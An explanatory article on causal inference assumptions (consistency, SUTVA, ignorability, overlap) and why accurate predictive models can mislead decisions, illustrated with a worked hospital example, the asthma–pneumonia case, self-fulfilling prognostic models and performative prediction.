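# Causal inference and the reliability of machine learning: ignorability, consistency, SUTVA and how to check them

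## Causal effects and the assumptions needed to learn them from data

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as what a drug does to the patients who take it or what a training scheme does to wages. Most machine learning deals with prediction, where a program finds regularities in past records and uses them to guess the outcome of a new case. A program can predict very well and still be a bad guide to action, because those regularities may not hold when someone intervenes or when the process that produced the records changes. Records can answer questions about actions only when combined with assumptions. The four main ones are consistency, no interference, ignorability and overlap. Statisticians developed them for field trials and medical studies, and machine learning researchers have since adopted them.

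A hypothetical hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, 400 with severe cases and 600 with mild ones. Doctors gave a treatment to 440 of them and not to the other 560.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (400) | 320 | 128 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Mild (600) | 120 | 6 (5%) | 480 | 48 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 440 | 134 (30.5%) | 560 | 88 (15.7%) |

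In the bottom row, the treatment appears to raise the death rate by about 15 percentage points. In the two rows above it, the death rate was lower among treated patients than untreated ones, by 10 points for severe cases and 5 for mild cases. Statisticians call this reversal the Yule–Simpson paradox. It arises here because doctors gave the treatment mostly to severe patients, who were already more likely to die.

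### Predicting an outcome and acting on it

Let T be the treatment (1 if a patient received it, 0 if not) and Y the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The 30.5% is then P(Y = 1 | T = 1), the share of deaths among patients who received the treatment. An administrator who knows only that a patient is on the treatment should predict a 30.5% chance of death. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the treatment needs a different number, P(Y(1) = 1), which is the share of patients who would die if the hospital treated all of them. Similarly, P(Y(0) = 1) is the share who would die if the hospital treated nobody.

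Each patient has two potential outcomes, whether or not they were treated: Y(1), the outcome that would follow treatment, and Y(0), the outcome that would follow no treatment. The effect of the treatment on that patient is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). If Y is 1 for death and 0 for survival, the effect is −1 for someone the treatment would save, 0 for someone whose outcome it would not change, and 1 for someone it would kill. An effect in this sense is always a comparison. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, insisted that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause, even if that other cause is only the absence of treatment.

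We can observe only one of each patient's two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the patient is treated and Y(0) if not. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Trying both options on the same person in turn does not generally reveal the causal effect. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, gives the example of someone with a persistent headache who takes an aspirin and feels better. The person before the aspirin and the person after it are two different units, with four potential outcomes between them, and two of the four are missing. The headache might have passed without the aspirin. Comparing before and after does sometimes work, as in Holland's example of a light switch, where hardly anyone doubts that flicking the switch turned the light on. But this also assumes that the light would otherwise have stayed off, which would be doubtful if the bulb had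 been flickering all evening.

Jerzy Neyman used the idea of potential outcomes for field trials in a 1923 Polish paper, one section of which appeared in English in 1990 as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman imagined one urn for each crop variety. Each urn holds one ball per plot of land, labelled with the yield that variety would give on that plot. Drawing a ball from one urn makes the balls for the same plot vanish from all the other urns, because a farmer can sow a plot with only one variety.

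Neyman considered only experiments. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended the ideas to nonrandomized studies. Holland judged this to be their first application to the study of causation itself, so he spoke of "Rubin's model", though Rubin would have traced the ideas back at least to the statistician R. A. Fisher. Ding reports that people at Berkeley call it the Neyman Model.

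What one can hope to learn, given the fundamental problem, is an average. The mean of a difference is the difference of the means, so

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

and different patients can supply the two terms on the right. This quantity is the average treatment effect. Its value depends on the population over which one averages. If X stands for covariates, meaning characteristics that the hospital recorded before treatment (here just severity), there is also an effect given covariates, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], with one value for each kind of patient. Averages can mislead anyone who reads them as facts about individuals. One of the exercises in Ding's book is to construct a treatment that has a positive average effect and yet benefits fewer than half of the people who get it.

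### The four assumptions

Even the notation Y(1) and Y(0) takes something for granted. In principle a patient's outcome could depend on what every other patient in the hospital receives. *Causal Inference* (2017), a review that treats the whole subject as a problem of missing data, therefore starts with one potential outcome for each possible assignment of treatments to the entire group. With 1,000 patients and two options, that makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ potential outcomes for each patient. The assumption of no interference cuts them down to two. A patient's outcome does not depend on the treatment that other patients receive:

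Yᵢ(t₁, …, tₙ) = Yᵢ(tᵢ).

Vaccines are the standard case where this fails, because one person's flu shot lowers the risk of that person's friends.

Consistency connects the potential outcomes with the records. The outcome that the hospital observes for a patient is the potential outcome under the treatment which that patient in fact received:

if T = t, then Y = Y(t), or equivalently Y = T·Y(1) + (1 − T)·Y(0).

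This looks like bookkeeping. It has content because "the treatment" has to mean one definite thing. If some doctors gave the drug within the hour and others the next morning, and the delay matters, then a patient has two different outcomes under treatment and the symbol Y(1) does not pick out either of them. (How definite a treatment has to be is a matter of dispute.)

Rubin (1980) combined these two requirements under the name stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) states it as the assumption that each unit has a unique outcome value for each treatment. This rules out both hidden versions of the treatment and influence from other units.

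Later writers use these terms differently. Singh (2019), in *Causal Inference Tutorial*, includes the absence of interference in consistency and uses SUTVA as another name for the combined assumption. The University of Oxford's lecture notes *Causal assumptions* define SUTVA as consistency plus no interference, but add that consistency already implicitly includes no interference. According to *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, epidemiologists often use SUTVA to mean only no interference. Machine-learning papers on effect estimation now usually state SUTVA at the outset, and *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* introduces it as a customary assumption. Readers should therefore check whether an author means both parts of SUTVA, as Rubin did, or only one.

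The third assumption, ignorability, concerns how patients came to receive what they received. Given the covariates, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes:

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ T | X,

where ⊥ stands for "is independent of". For the hospital this means that among severe patients, knowing whom the doctors chose to treat gives no further clue to how a patient would fare with the treatment or without it, and likewise among mild patients. Newcomers often misread the formula as a claim that treatment is unrelated to the observed outcome Y. It makes no such claim. If the treatment works, Y certainly depends on T. What must not depend on T is the pair of outcomes that each patient had in store beforehand.

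Ding explains the condition in terms of how the data are generated. Ignorability holds if the covariates X affect both the doctors' decision and the patient's prospects, and everything else that affects the decision is unrelated to everything else that affects the prospects. It generally fails if an unrecorded factor affects both, such as frailty that a doctor notices at the bedside but doesn't write down.

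Ignorability has more names than any other assumption discussed here. Ding lists unconfoundedness, selection on observables and conditional independence. Singh and the Oxford notes call it conditional exchangeability, and the Oxford notes also use "causal sufficiency" and "no unobserved confounding". The term "no hidden bias" appears in educational statistics, for instance in *Causal inference with large‑scale assessments in education from a Bayesian perspective*. For most purposes, all of these terms mean the same thing.

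Overlap, finally, requires that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of going without it:

0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x that occurs in the population.

Overlap is also called positivity or common support. The probability in the middle is the propensity score, which Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced in the 1983 paper. In the hospital it is 320/400, or 80%, for severe patients and 120/600, or 20%, for mild ones. Both are well away from 0 and 1, so overlap holds. The University of Oxford notes also give a stricter version, which keeps the propensity score at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, because estimates become erratic when it gets too close to either.

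Rosenbaum and Rubin combined ignorability and overlap into a single condition called strong ignorability. Ding's book instead uses "strong ignorability" for the independence statement alone, applied to both potential outcomes jointly, while "ignorability" means independence for each of them separately. Ding regards the difference between joint and separate independence as a technicality and ignores it. Whether the term includes overlap matters more, because an analyst can look for gaps in overlap by counting patients but can't confirm ignorability that way.

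### From the assumptions to a formula

A causal quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, it can be written as a function of the distribution of the observed data. To identify the average treatment effect, it is enough to identify E[Y(t)], the mean outcome if everyone received treatment t, for each treatment t. The derivation takes three lines and assumes no interference from the start, since Y(t) would otherwise have no fixed meaning.

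E[Y(t)] = Σₓ E[Y(t) | X = x] P(X = x)

This first line is ordinary probability. The overall mean is the mean within each group, weighted by the size of the group.

E[Y(t)] = Σₓ E[Y(t) | T = t, X = x] P(X = x)

The second line uses ignorability. Within a group of patients with the same X, those who received t have the same average outcome as the whole group would have if everyone in it received t, so their mean equals the mean we need for the group. This step also requires overlap, because if no patient with X = x ever received t, there is nobody to average over and the expression is undefined.

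E[Y(t)] = Σₓ E[Y | T = t, X = x] P(X = x)

The third line uses consistency. For patients who received t, the potential outcome Y(t) is the recorded outcome, so Y can replace Y(t). The right-hand side now contains only observable quantities, and the result is called the adjustment formula, standardization or, following the epidemiologist James Robins, the g-formula. Rosenbaum and Rubin describe it as a two-step procedure, which first draws a covariate value at random from the entire population, treated and untreated together, and then compares one treated and one untreated unit that both have that value. The expected difference in their outcomes is the average treatment effect.

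For the hospital, with 40% severe and 60% mild patients, the formula gives

E[Y(1)] = 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19

E[Y(0)] = 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26.

If the hospital treated everyone, 19% of patients would die, compared with 26% if it treated no one. The treatment therefore prevents 7 deaths per 100 patients, even though it appeared to increase deaths in the raw comparison.

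Both calculations use the same four death rates and, as Ding points out, differ only in the weights. The adjustment formula weights the rates in both arms by the severity mix of the whole population, 40% severe and 60% mild. The raw comparison weights each arm's rates by that arm's own mix, which is 73% severe among the treated and 14% severe among the untreated. With common weights the reversal cannot happen, because the average effect is then a weighted average of the effects in severe and mild patients, and the treatment benefits both.

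One can also calculate the selection bias, which is the gap in death rates that would have existed between the two groups with no treatment at all. Under the same assumptions, half of the 320 severe patients and a tenth of the 120 mild patients in the treated group would have died without the treatment, which is 172 of 440, or 39.1%. Of the untreated patients, 15.7% died, so the selection bias is 23.4 points. The treatment lowered the treated patients' death rate by 8.6 points, from 39.1% to 30.5%. The bias of +23.4 and the effect of −8.6 add up to the misleading +14.7 of the raw comparison, up to rounding.

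The 7-point benefit depends on the second line of the derivation. Of the 400 severe patients, 80 went untreated, and using the formula means assuming that 40% of them would have died under treatment, the same share as among the 320 who were treated. If doctors had instead withheld the drug from patients with failing kidneys, and 60% of those 80 would have died on it, the risk under treatment for severe patients would be 44% (128 deaths plus 48, out of 400), but all 1,000 records would be the same. This is why *Causal Inference* calls ignorability untestable in observational studies, where neither the design nor the data can guarantee it.

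### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Researchers often use causal graphs to argue about which covariates belong in X. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may affect the second directly. Following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. The assumptions lie mostly in the arrows left out because, as Singh notes, a missing arrow means that there is no direct effect.

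Severity is a confounder. It has an arrow into treatment, because doctors consider it when choosing treatment, and an arrow into death. A confounder makes treatment and outcome associated even if the treatment does nothing, and adjusting for it removes that part of the association.

A mediator is a variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome. If the drug works by lowering fever, the graph runs from treatment to fever to death. Comparing treated and untreated patients who had the same temperature a day later would hide the benefit of lowering the fever, and if the drug works in no other way, it would appear to have no effect.

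A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others. Suppose the drug sometimes causes a rash, and the only other cause of the rash is a dangerous infection that is equally common in treated and untreated patients. Treatment and infection are then unrelated among patients in general but strongly related among patients with a rash, because an untreated patient with a rash must have the infection, while a treated one may only be reacting to the drug. An analyst who looks only at patients with a rash will find that the untreated die more often and conclude that the drug saves lives, even if it doesn't.

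Adjusting for every variable in the dataset is therefore a mistake. Rosenbaum and Rubin include in X only variables measured before treatment, which excludes the fever and the rash. The back-door criterion is a more complete rule for using the graph to choose a sufficient set of covariates.

### What randomization secures

Now suppose that the hospital had assigned treatment by lottery. A lottery ignores severity, frailty, failing kidneys and anything else that nobody wrote down, so T is independent of Y(0) and Y(1) without conditioning on any covariates. Then E[Y(1)] = E[Y(1) | T = 1] = E[Y | T = 1], and the same holds for the untreated, so the raw comparison is now correct. About 40% of each arm would be severe, apart from chance variation, and the death rates would be near 19% and 26%. The lottery also ensures overlap, since every patient has a known chance of either result. Ding considers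 balance in potential outcomes a much stronger guarantee than balance in the recorded covariates, which is why an experiment is preferable even to a careful adjustment.

A simulation in Ding's book shows how much the difference between treated and untreated patients can depend on how treatment is assigned. It creates 500 patients whose two potential outcomes are both known, with higher values being better. The average effect is about −0.5, so the treatment is harmful on average. A "perfect doctor", who knows each patient's individual effect, treats only those whom the treatment will not hurt, and the treated patients' average outcome is 2.17 higher than that of the untreated. A "clueless doctor" flips a coin for each patient, and the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. The perfect doctor is much better for patients, but this doctor's data give a badly wrong estimate of the average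 effect because the choice of whom to treat depends on the potential outcomes.

Randomizing who gets the treatment guarantees neither half of SUTVA, because it does not fix what the treatment consists of or stop patients from affecting one another. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives the example of a study of paracetamol for chronic pain in which some participants take one dose a week and others one a day. If people were randomized to "paracetamol" without a fixed dose, ignorability would still hold. But the result would be an average over the mix of doses people happened to take, and a clinic with a different mix could see a different effect.

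Medical papers differ somewhat on whether randomization rules out interference. *Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses*, a guide built around a COVID-19 study, says that a gold-standard randomized trial satisfies all the assumptions by construction. This seems to conflict with an example in the same passage, in which the treatment cures one patient in a trial and so frees hospital resources for an untreated patient in the next room. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on clinical trials, is more careful. It lists no interference and consistency separately from ignorable assignment. It says the assumption of no interference is questionable when the outcome is a communicable disease, but defensible if the trial enrolls only a small fraction of the people at risk. In the hospital example, if treated patients recovered sooner and left the nurses more time for everyone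 else, some of the benefit would reach the untreated arm, and even a perfectly randomized trial would understate the difference between treating everyone and treating no one.

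## When an accurate predictor gives the wrong answer about an action

If doctors keep treating patients as they did before, a model that predicts well is enough for many questions about hospital records, without random assignment of treatment or causal assumptions. Accurate prediction is no longer enough when doctors plan to change whom they treat or want to know what a change would achieve.

### Three kinds of question

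| Kind of question | Hospital example | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction in an unchanged process | What share of treated patients will die next year if doctors prescribe as before? | 30.5% | New patients resemble the old ones and receive care in the same way |
| Prediction after the process changes | What share of treated patients will die once the hospital treats everyone? | 19% | A relationship that survives the change |
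| Effect of an action | How many deaths does treating everyone prevent, compared with treating no one? | 7 per 100 patients | An experiment, or the four assumptions |

An analyst can check an ordinary prediction by testing the model on records held back from training. This check doesn't work for the other two questions, because the held-back records also come from the old process. *From algorithms to action* points out that an ordinary medical model estimates the chance of an outcome assuming that doctors keep making the same treatment decisions.

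Knowing how the answer will be used helps to identify which kind of question one has. If a hospital forecasts deaths to plan its mortuary space, the forecast will not change who dies, but it may if doctors use it to choose treatments.

QRISK is a British score for a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and national guidelines recommend that doctors consider statins for anyone above 10%. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* explains that this decision requires the person's risk if they take no statin. Excluding people who already take statins at the start is not enough to estimate that risk accurately, because others begin treatment later and the drug then affects their outcomes.

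### When the hospital treats everyone

Suppose the hospital has a model that uses treatment but not severity. It predicts a 30.5% chance of death for every treated patient, which exactly matches the death rate among treated patients in the old records. When the hospital then starts treating everyone, the model predicts 305 deaths per 1,000 patients, but only 190 die.

The drug works as well as it did before. What has changed is the mix of patients who receive it. The death rate among the treated is

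P(Y = 1 | T = 1) = Σₓ P(Y = 1 | T = 1, X = x) P(X = x | T = 1),

and the last factor depends on the doctors' habits. Under the old habits 73% of treated patients were severe cases, and under the new policy 40% are. If the hospital treated only mild cases, the rate would be 5%, and if it treated only severe ones, 40%.

A model that also uses severity predicts 40% for treated severe patients and 5% for treated mild ones. Under the new policy these average to 19%, which is correct. Under ignorability and consistency, these rates are the risks that each kind of patient would face under treatment, and those do not depend on how doctors choose. (The new policy must also leave the treatment itself unchanged and not, for instance, overstretch the nurses.)

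In the previous section's example with unrecorded kidney failure, treating everyone leads to 206 deaths per 1,000. The model that includes severity still predicts 190, although its predictions were perfect under the old policy. A failure of ignorability can therefore leave a model's predictions accurate for years, then make them wrong when the hospital changes its policy.

The same reasoning applies to any rule for choosing treatments. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) define the value of a policy as the average outcome if doctors followed it, and note that estimating this value commonly relies on the same assumptions as estimating a treatment effect. Assuming severity is the only confounder, the hospital can expect 190 deaths per 1,000 if it treats everyone, 220 if it treats only severe cases, 230 if it treats only mild ones and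 260 if it treats no one, compared with 222 under its old practice.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a project involving several institutions tried out machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The idea was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

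Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that sent them home because of their low risk scores would have withheld the care that made those scores low.

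The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural network, but they decided not to use it on patients because they could not interpret it and so could not tell what similar patterns it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have appeared to be at low risk because they received aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead, where anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

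Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which recorded 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They used a model that adds up separate risk scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so a doctor can view each score as a graph. On the 4,352 patients set aside for testing, it reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It also contained the asthma pattern. They proposed either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the model's predicted risk, and they suspected the same cause. Researchers on the earlier project had not noticed these two patterns.

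Redrawing a graph by hand removes a dangerous prediction, but it does not estimate how many asthma patients would die if sent home. If doctors admitted nearly all of them, overlap almost fails and the records can hardly be used to estimate that number. The repair also depends on someone noticing that the pattern is odd. If good care had made a dangerous condition look average, a reader could easily have missed the problem.

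In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) called the original model good for health insurers but said it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to asthma patients under the care they usually get.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

If hospitals had sent asthma patients home, staff might have noticed the error, because patients with low scores would have begun to die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that is harder to detect, in which a model harms patients and afterwards ranks them more accurately than before.

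Their example is a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. The patients who lose it are the ones it helped most, so they die sooner, and the survival gap between the two groups, which the model relied on, widens.

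The formal result covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature that doctors previously ignored, and the old policy was to treat everyone or to treat no one. Under the new policy, doctors treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the outcome is survival and the treatment never lowers anyone's chances, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the new policy is harmful whenever the treatment would have helped the group that loses it. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on the old records.

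Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone but then, to save a scarce drug, withholds it from severe cases because a model gives them a high risk of death. Deaths among severe patients rise from 160 to 200, while deaths among mild patients stay at 30. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in a 2023 preprint that, for a model with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the share of deaths that occur in the high-risk group and the share of survivors who come from the low-risk group. These shares were 160/190 and 570/810 before the change and are 200/230 and 570/770 after it, so the AUC rises from 0.77 to 0.80.

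| Old policy | New policy | Deaths per 1,000 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only mild cases | 190, then 230 | 0.77, then 0.80 |
| Treat no one | Treat only severe cases | 260, then 220 | 0.75, then 0.71 |

In the bottom row, the model saves 40 lives and its AUC drops. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the beneficial one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found larger changes in AUC in simulations without extreme treatment effects, where some harmful policies raised it by more than 0.1.

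Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, reveals more. In the harmful case, the model predicts that 40% of severe patients will die, and 50% do. But the model is also miscalibrated in the beneficial case, where it predicts 50% and 40% die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed any group's outcomes, and they conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. That seems slightly too strong, because a model that led doctors to stop a burdensome treatment that wasn't helping anyone would leave survival unchanged but still make patients better off.

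The evidence consists of a proof and simulations, so it is unclear how often this happens in real hospitals. But doctors already use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. Under that rule, doctors would not find out if ECMO got better at saving these patients, because none of them would receive it.

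Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment provides weaker evidence, because other things in the hospital may also have changed.

### Models that change their own data

Hospitals often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on newer records. In the harmful case, the retrained model predicts 50% for severe patients, doctors keep withholding the drug, and half of the severe patients die. The predictions are now perfectly calibrated, but 40 more people per 1,000 die than under the original policy.

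Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer a higher interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that it brings about:

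PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ measures the error on a single case Z. In causal terms, deploying a model is an intervention, and D(θ) is the distribution that follows from it.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced, so that retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of the available models. Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that these can differ. To put numbers on their example, suppose a feature X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the model predicts ½ + θX as the chance of heads, and the true chance is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX. The last term is the prediction's influence on the coin.

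Before anyone deploys a model, the best choice is θ = 0.2, which predicts heads 70% of the time when X = 1. Deploying that model raises the frequency of heads to 74%. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and heads comes up 75% of the time. Yet the model with the smallest squared error once deployed has θ = ⅓. It predicts 83%, and heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its error is smaller because its exaggerated forecasts push the coin closer to certainty, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

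A video platform can reduce its prediction errors by finding out what people like or by pushing them towards what it predicts well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call the first learning and the second steering. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never provide evidence against it. In the hospital, a stable model can keep the drug from severely ill patients forever. A model's stability or optimality reflects deaths only if the measure of error includes them.

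Much of the work since 2020 is about when retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the error measure is suitably smooth and curved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report extensions to models that learn from one case at a time, to several competing models, and to generative models trained partly on their own output. For these generative models, convergence requires that the share of generated data be small enough.

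Finding an optimal model is usually much harder. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that one can check stability with data from the current model alone, but optimality depends on how every other model would have performed after deployment. They also describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. This system is meant to influence outcomes, so when a student graduates despite the forecast, the school has succeeded even though the model's prediction was wrong.

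Detecting whether predictions affect outcomes is itself a causal problem. A deployed model gives the same score to everyone with the same features, so overlap fails and the records contain no similar people with different scores to compare. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes creating that comparison with randomized tests during data collection, which would let developers detect the effect before they deploy a model.

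### Misreading feature importance

A feature-importance score measures how much a feature contributes to a model's predictions. One such score, which Caruana and colleagues discuss, is the drop in AUC when a term is removed. Calculating it doesn't involve changing the feature in a real patient, yet people often treat the features that matter most to a model as a list of things to change.

In the hospital example, treatment raises the predicted risk of death in the model without severity and lowers it in the model with severity. Both models describe the records correctly, but anyone who used the first to decide on treatment would stop using a drug that saves lives. This also happens with real drugs. According to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), predictive models commonly give blood-pressure medication a coefficient with the opposite sign to its causal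 effect.

Some features predict an outcome without themselves causing it. The pneumonia model gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, probably because doctors do not order it for people who look healthy. Cancelling the test would lower a patient's predicted risk without improving their health. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, give the example of a hospital room number, which can predict infection because earlier occupants were infected. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books after learning that the number of books at home predicts success at school.

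A feature's importance can also understate its effect. If a model already includes a mediator, such as the patient's temperature the next day, a drug that works only through that mediator adds nothing to the prediction, even if it saves many lives.

Changing a feature in the model and observing how the prediction changes does not solve this problem. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* notes that comparing predictions with and without a treatment can estimate its effect, but that the estimate is valid only when supported by causal inference. An analyst who wants to estimate the effects of several features this way has to defend the assumptions for each one separately, because covariates that are appropriate to adjust for when estimating one feature's effect may be mediators or colliders for another.

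### Tasks that need only prediction

Some researchers think such warnings have gone too far. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) responded to an article that concluded any non-causal prediction model may be futile at best and harmful at worst. They called this conclusion overstated and misleading because clinical prediction models aim to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, which doesn't require the predictors to be causes.

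Accurate prediction is enough for many tasks. A nurse deciding which patients to watch most closely tonight should use every sign that predicts trouble, including the temperature reading that an analyst of the drug's effect has to leave out. Whether closer watching helps those patients is a separate, causal question. Accurate prediction is much less adequate for a score that decides who receives a drug.

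Causal methods need assumptions that the records cannot confirm, and Tjandra and colleagues advise treating their results on observational data as hypotheses rather than findings. Causal methods can also make predictions worse. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* considers models in which researchers fix a drug's coefficient at its causal value, taken from outside the model. These models predict less accurately because the best coefficient for prediction also reflects why the patient is on the drug. The paper proposes using two models. An ordinary predictive model estimates the patient's risk at the first visit, assuming that current treatments continue, and a causal model then accounts for any later change in treatment.

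## Defining the treatment precisely: the consistency assumption

The hospital's records label patients "treated" or "untreated", but neither word has been defined yet. Before calculating anything, an analyst should write down the treatment, the comparison, who is eligible, when follow-up starts and what outcome counts. For the hospital, the treatment might be a full dose of the drug at admission, and the comparison no drug. Eligible patients would be those who have never taken the drug, follow-up would start at admission, and the outcome would be death within a year. Anything missing from the description can vary from patient to patient without the analyst noticing.

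### One label, two doses

Suppose an audit of the 320 treated severe patients finds that 160 of them got a full dose and 160 only half a dose. On the full dose 48 died (30%), and on the half dose 80 died (50%). Together that makes 128 deaths, the 40% in the original table. Untreated severe patients also died at a rate of 50%, so the half dose achieved nothing, and the 10-point benefit was an average of 20 points and zero. (This takes for granted that doctors chose the dose without regard to a patient's prospects.)

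If a patient would survive on the full dose and die on the half dose, Y(1) has no single value, so Y = Y(T) fails. This can mislead others who use the result. Suppose a second hospital adopts the drug after reading that it cuts deaths among severe patients from 50% to 40%, but gives 90% of them the half dose. With death rates of 50% on the half dose and 30% on the full dose, the hospital's death rate among these patients will be 0.90 × 50% + 0.10 × 30% = 48%.

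| Share of treated severe patients on the half dose | Deaths among them | Benefit over no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20 points |
| 50% (first hospital) | 40% | 10 points |
| 90% (second hospital) | 48% | 2 points |

A larger study at the first hospital would only have measured the 40% more precisely.

When the dose is on record, it belongs in the definition of the treatment rather than among the model's covariates. Tjandra and colleagues warn that adjusting for dose as if it were a confounder can hide the treatment effect. In the hospital every untreated patient has a dose of zero, so once a model includes dose, the treatment variable adds no further information.

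Many everyday labels cover several versions of a treatment. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2020) uses the example of "starting breastfeeding", which includes mothers who stop within weeks and mothers who continue for months, with or without formula, at the breast or from a bottle. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) points out that consistency doesn't require versions to be identical, only that the variation make no meaningful difference to the effect. Whether it does depends on the outcome. Giving a drug in the evening instead of the morning might change how well patients sleep but not whether they survive.

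### Obesity and mortality

The best-known argument about consistency concerns body weight. Many observational studies had estimated a strong effect of obesity on mortality. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) argued that these studies violate consistency because they did not specify which interventions on body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) they were comparing. Different ways of reaching the same BMI may lead to different mortality.

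A person's BMI can fall from 32 to 26 because of dieting, stomach surgery or cancer. People in these three groups have very different chances of surviving the next five years. A dataset that records only BMI combines the groups in whatever proportions occurred, and that mixture is not what a doctor recommends when advising a patient to lose weight.

The economist John DiNardo made much the same complaint, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *John Dinardo hates Freakonomics* (2008). One of his examples was the weight-loss drug Redux, which was linked to heart problems. The consensus was that these came from the drug's side effects, not from being thinner. DiNardo thought it was clearer, and more useful for policy, to discuss the effect of Redux or of exercise than the effect of obesity.

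### Assumption or theorem?

In 2009, Cole and Frangakis, and separately VanderWeele, described consistency as an assumption that can fail and introduced notation to make it explicit. Judea Pearl replied in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* (2010) that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, even when versions of a treatment have side effects.

The theorem follows from Pearl's definition of a potential outcome. A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, such as Y = f(T, U), where U stands for everything else that affects the outcome. Y(t) is defined as f(t, U), the value the equation gives when t replaces T. For a patient who had T = t, the recorded outcome Y is also f(t, U), so Y must equal Y(t).

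The two doses show that the equation was wrong and should have been Y = f(T, D, U), where D is the dose. They do not refute the theorem. Pearl wants analysts to put such warnings into the graph or the equations instead of into a separate assumption. An analyst who doesn't know about the half doses makes the same mistake in either system, so this part of the dispute is mostly about where to write the assumption down.

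Whether obesity has a well-defined effect on death is disputed. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, grants that BMI is a crude proxy and that a proper description of obesity would need many measurements, but considers the effect perfectly well defined given such a description. It is the effect of setting a person's body fat to some level, changing nothing else directly, and letting the body respond. In Pearl's view, diet and surgery only roughly approximate this change, and their side effects are separate facts about diet and surgery.

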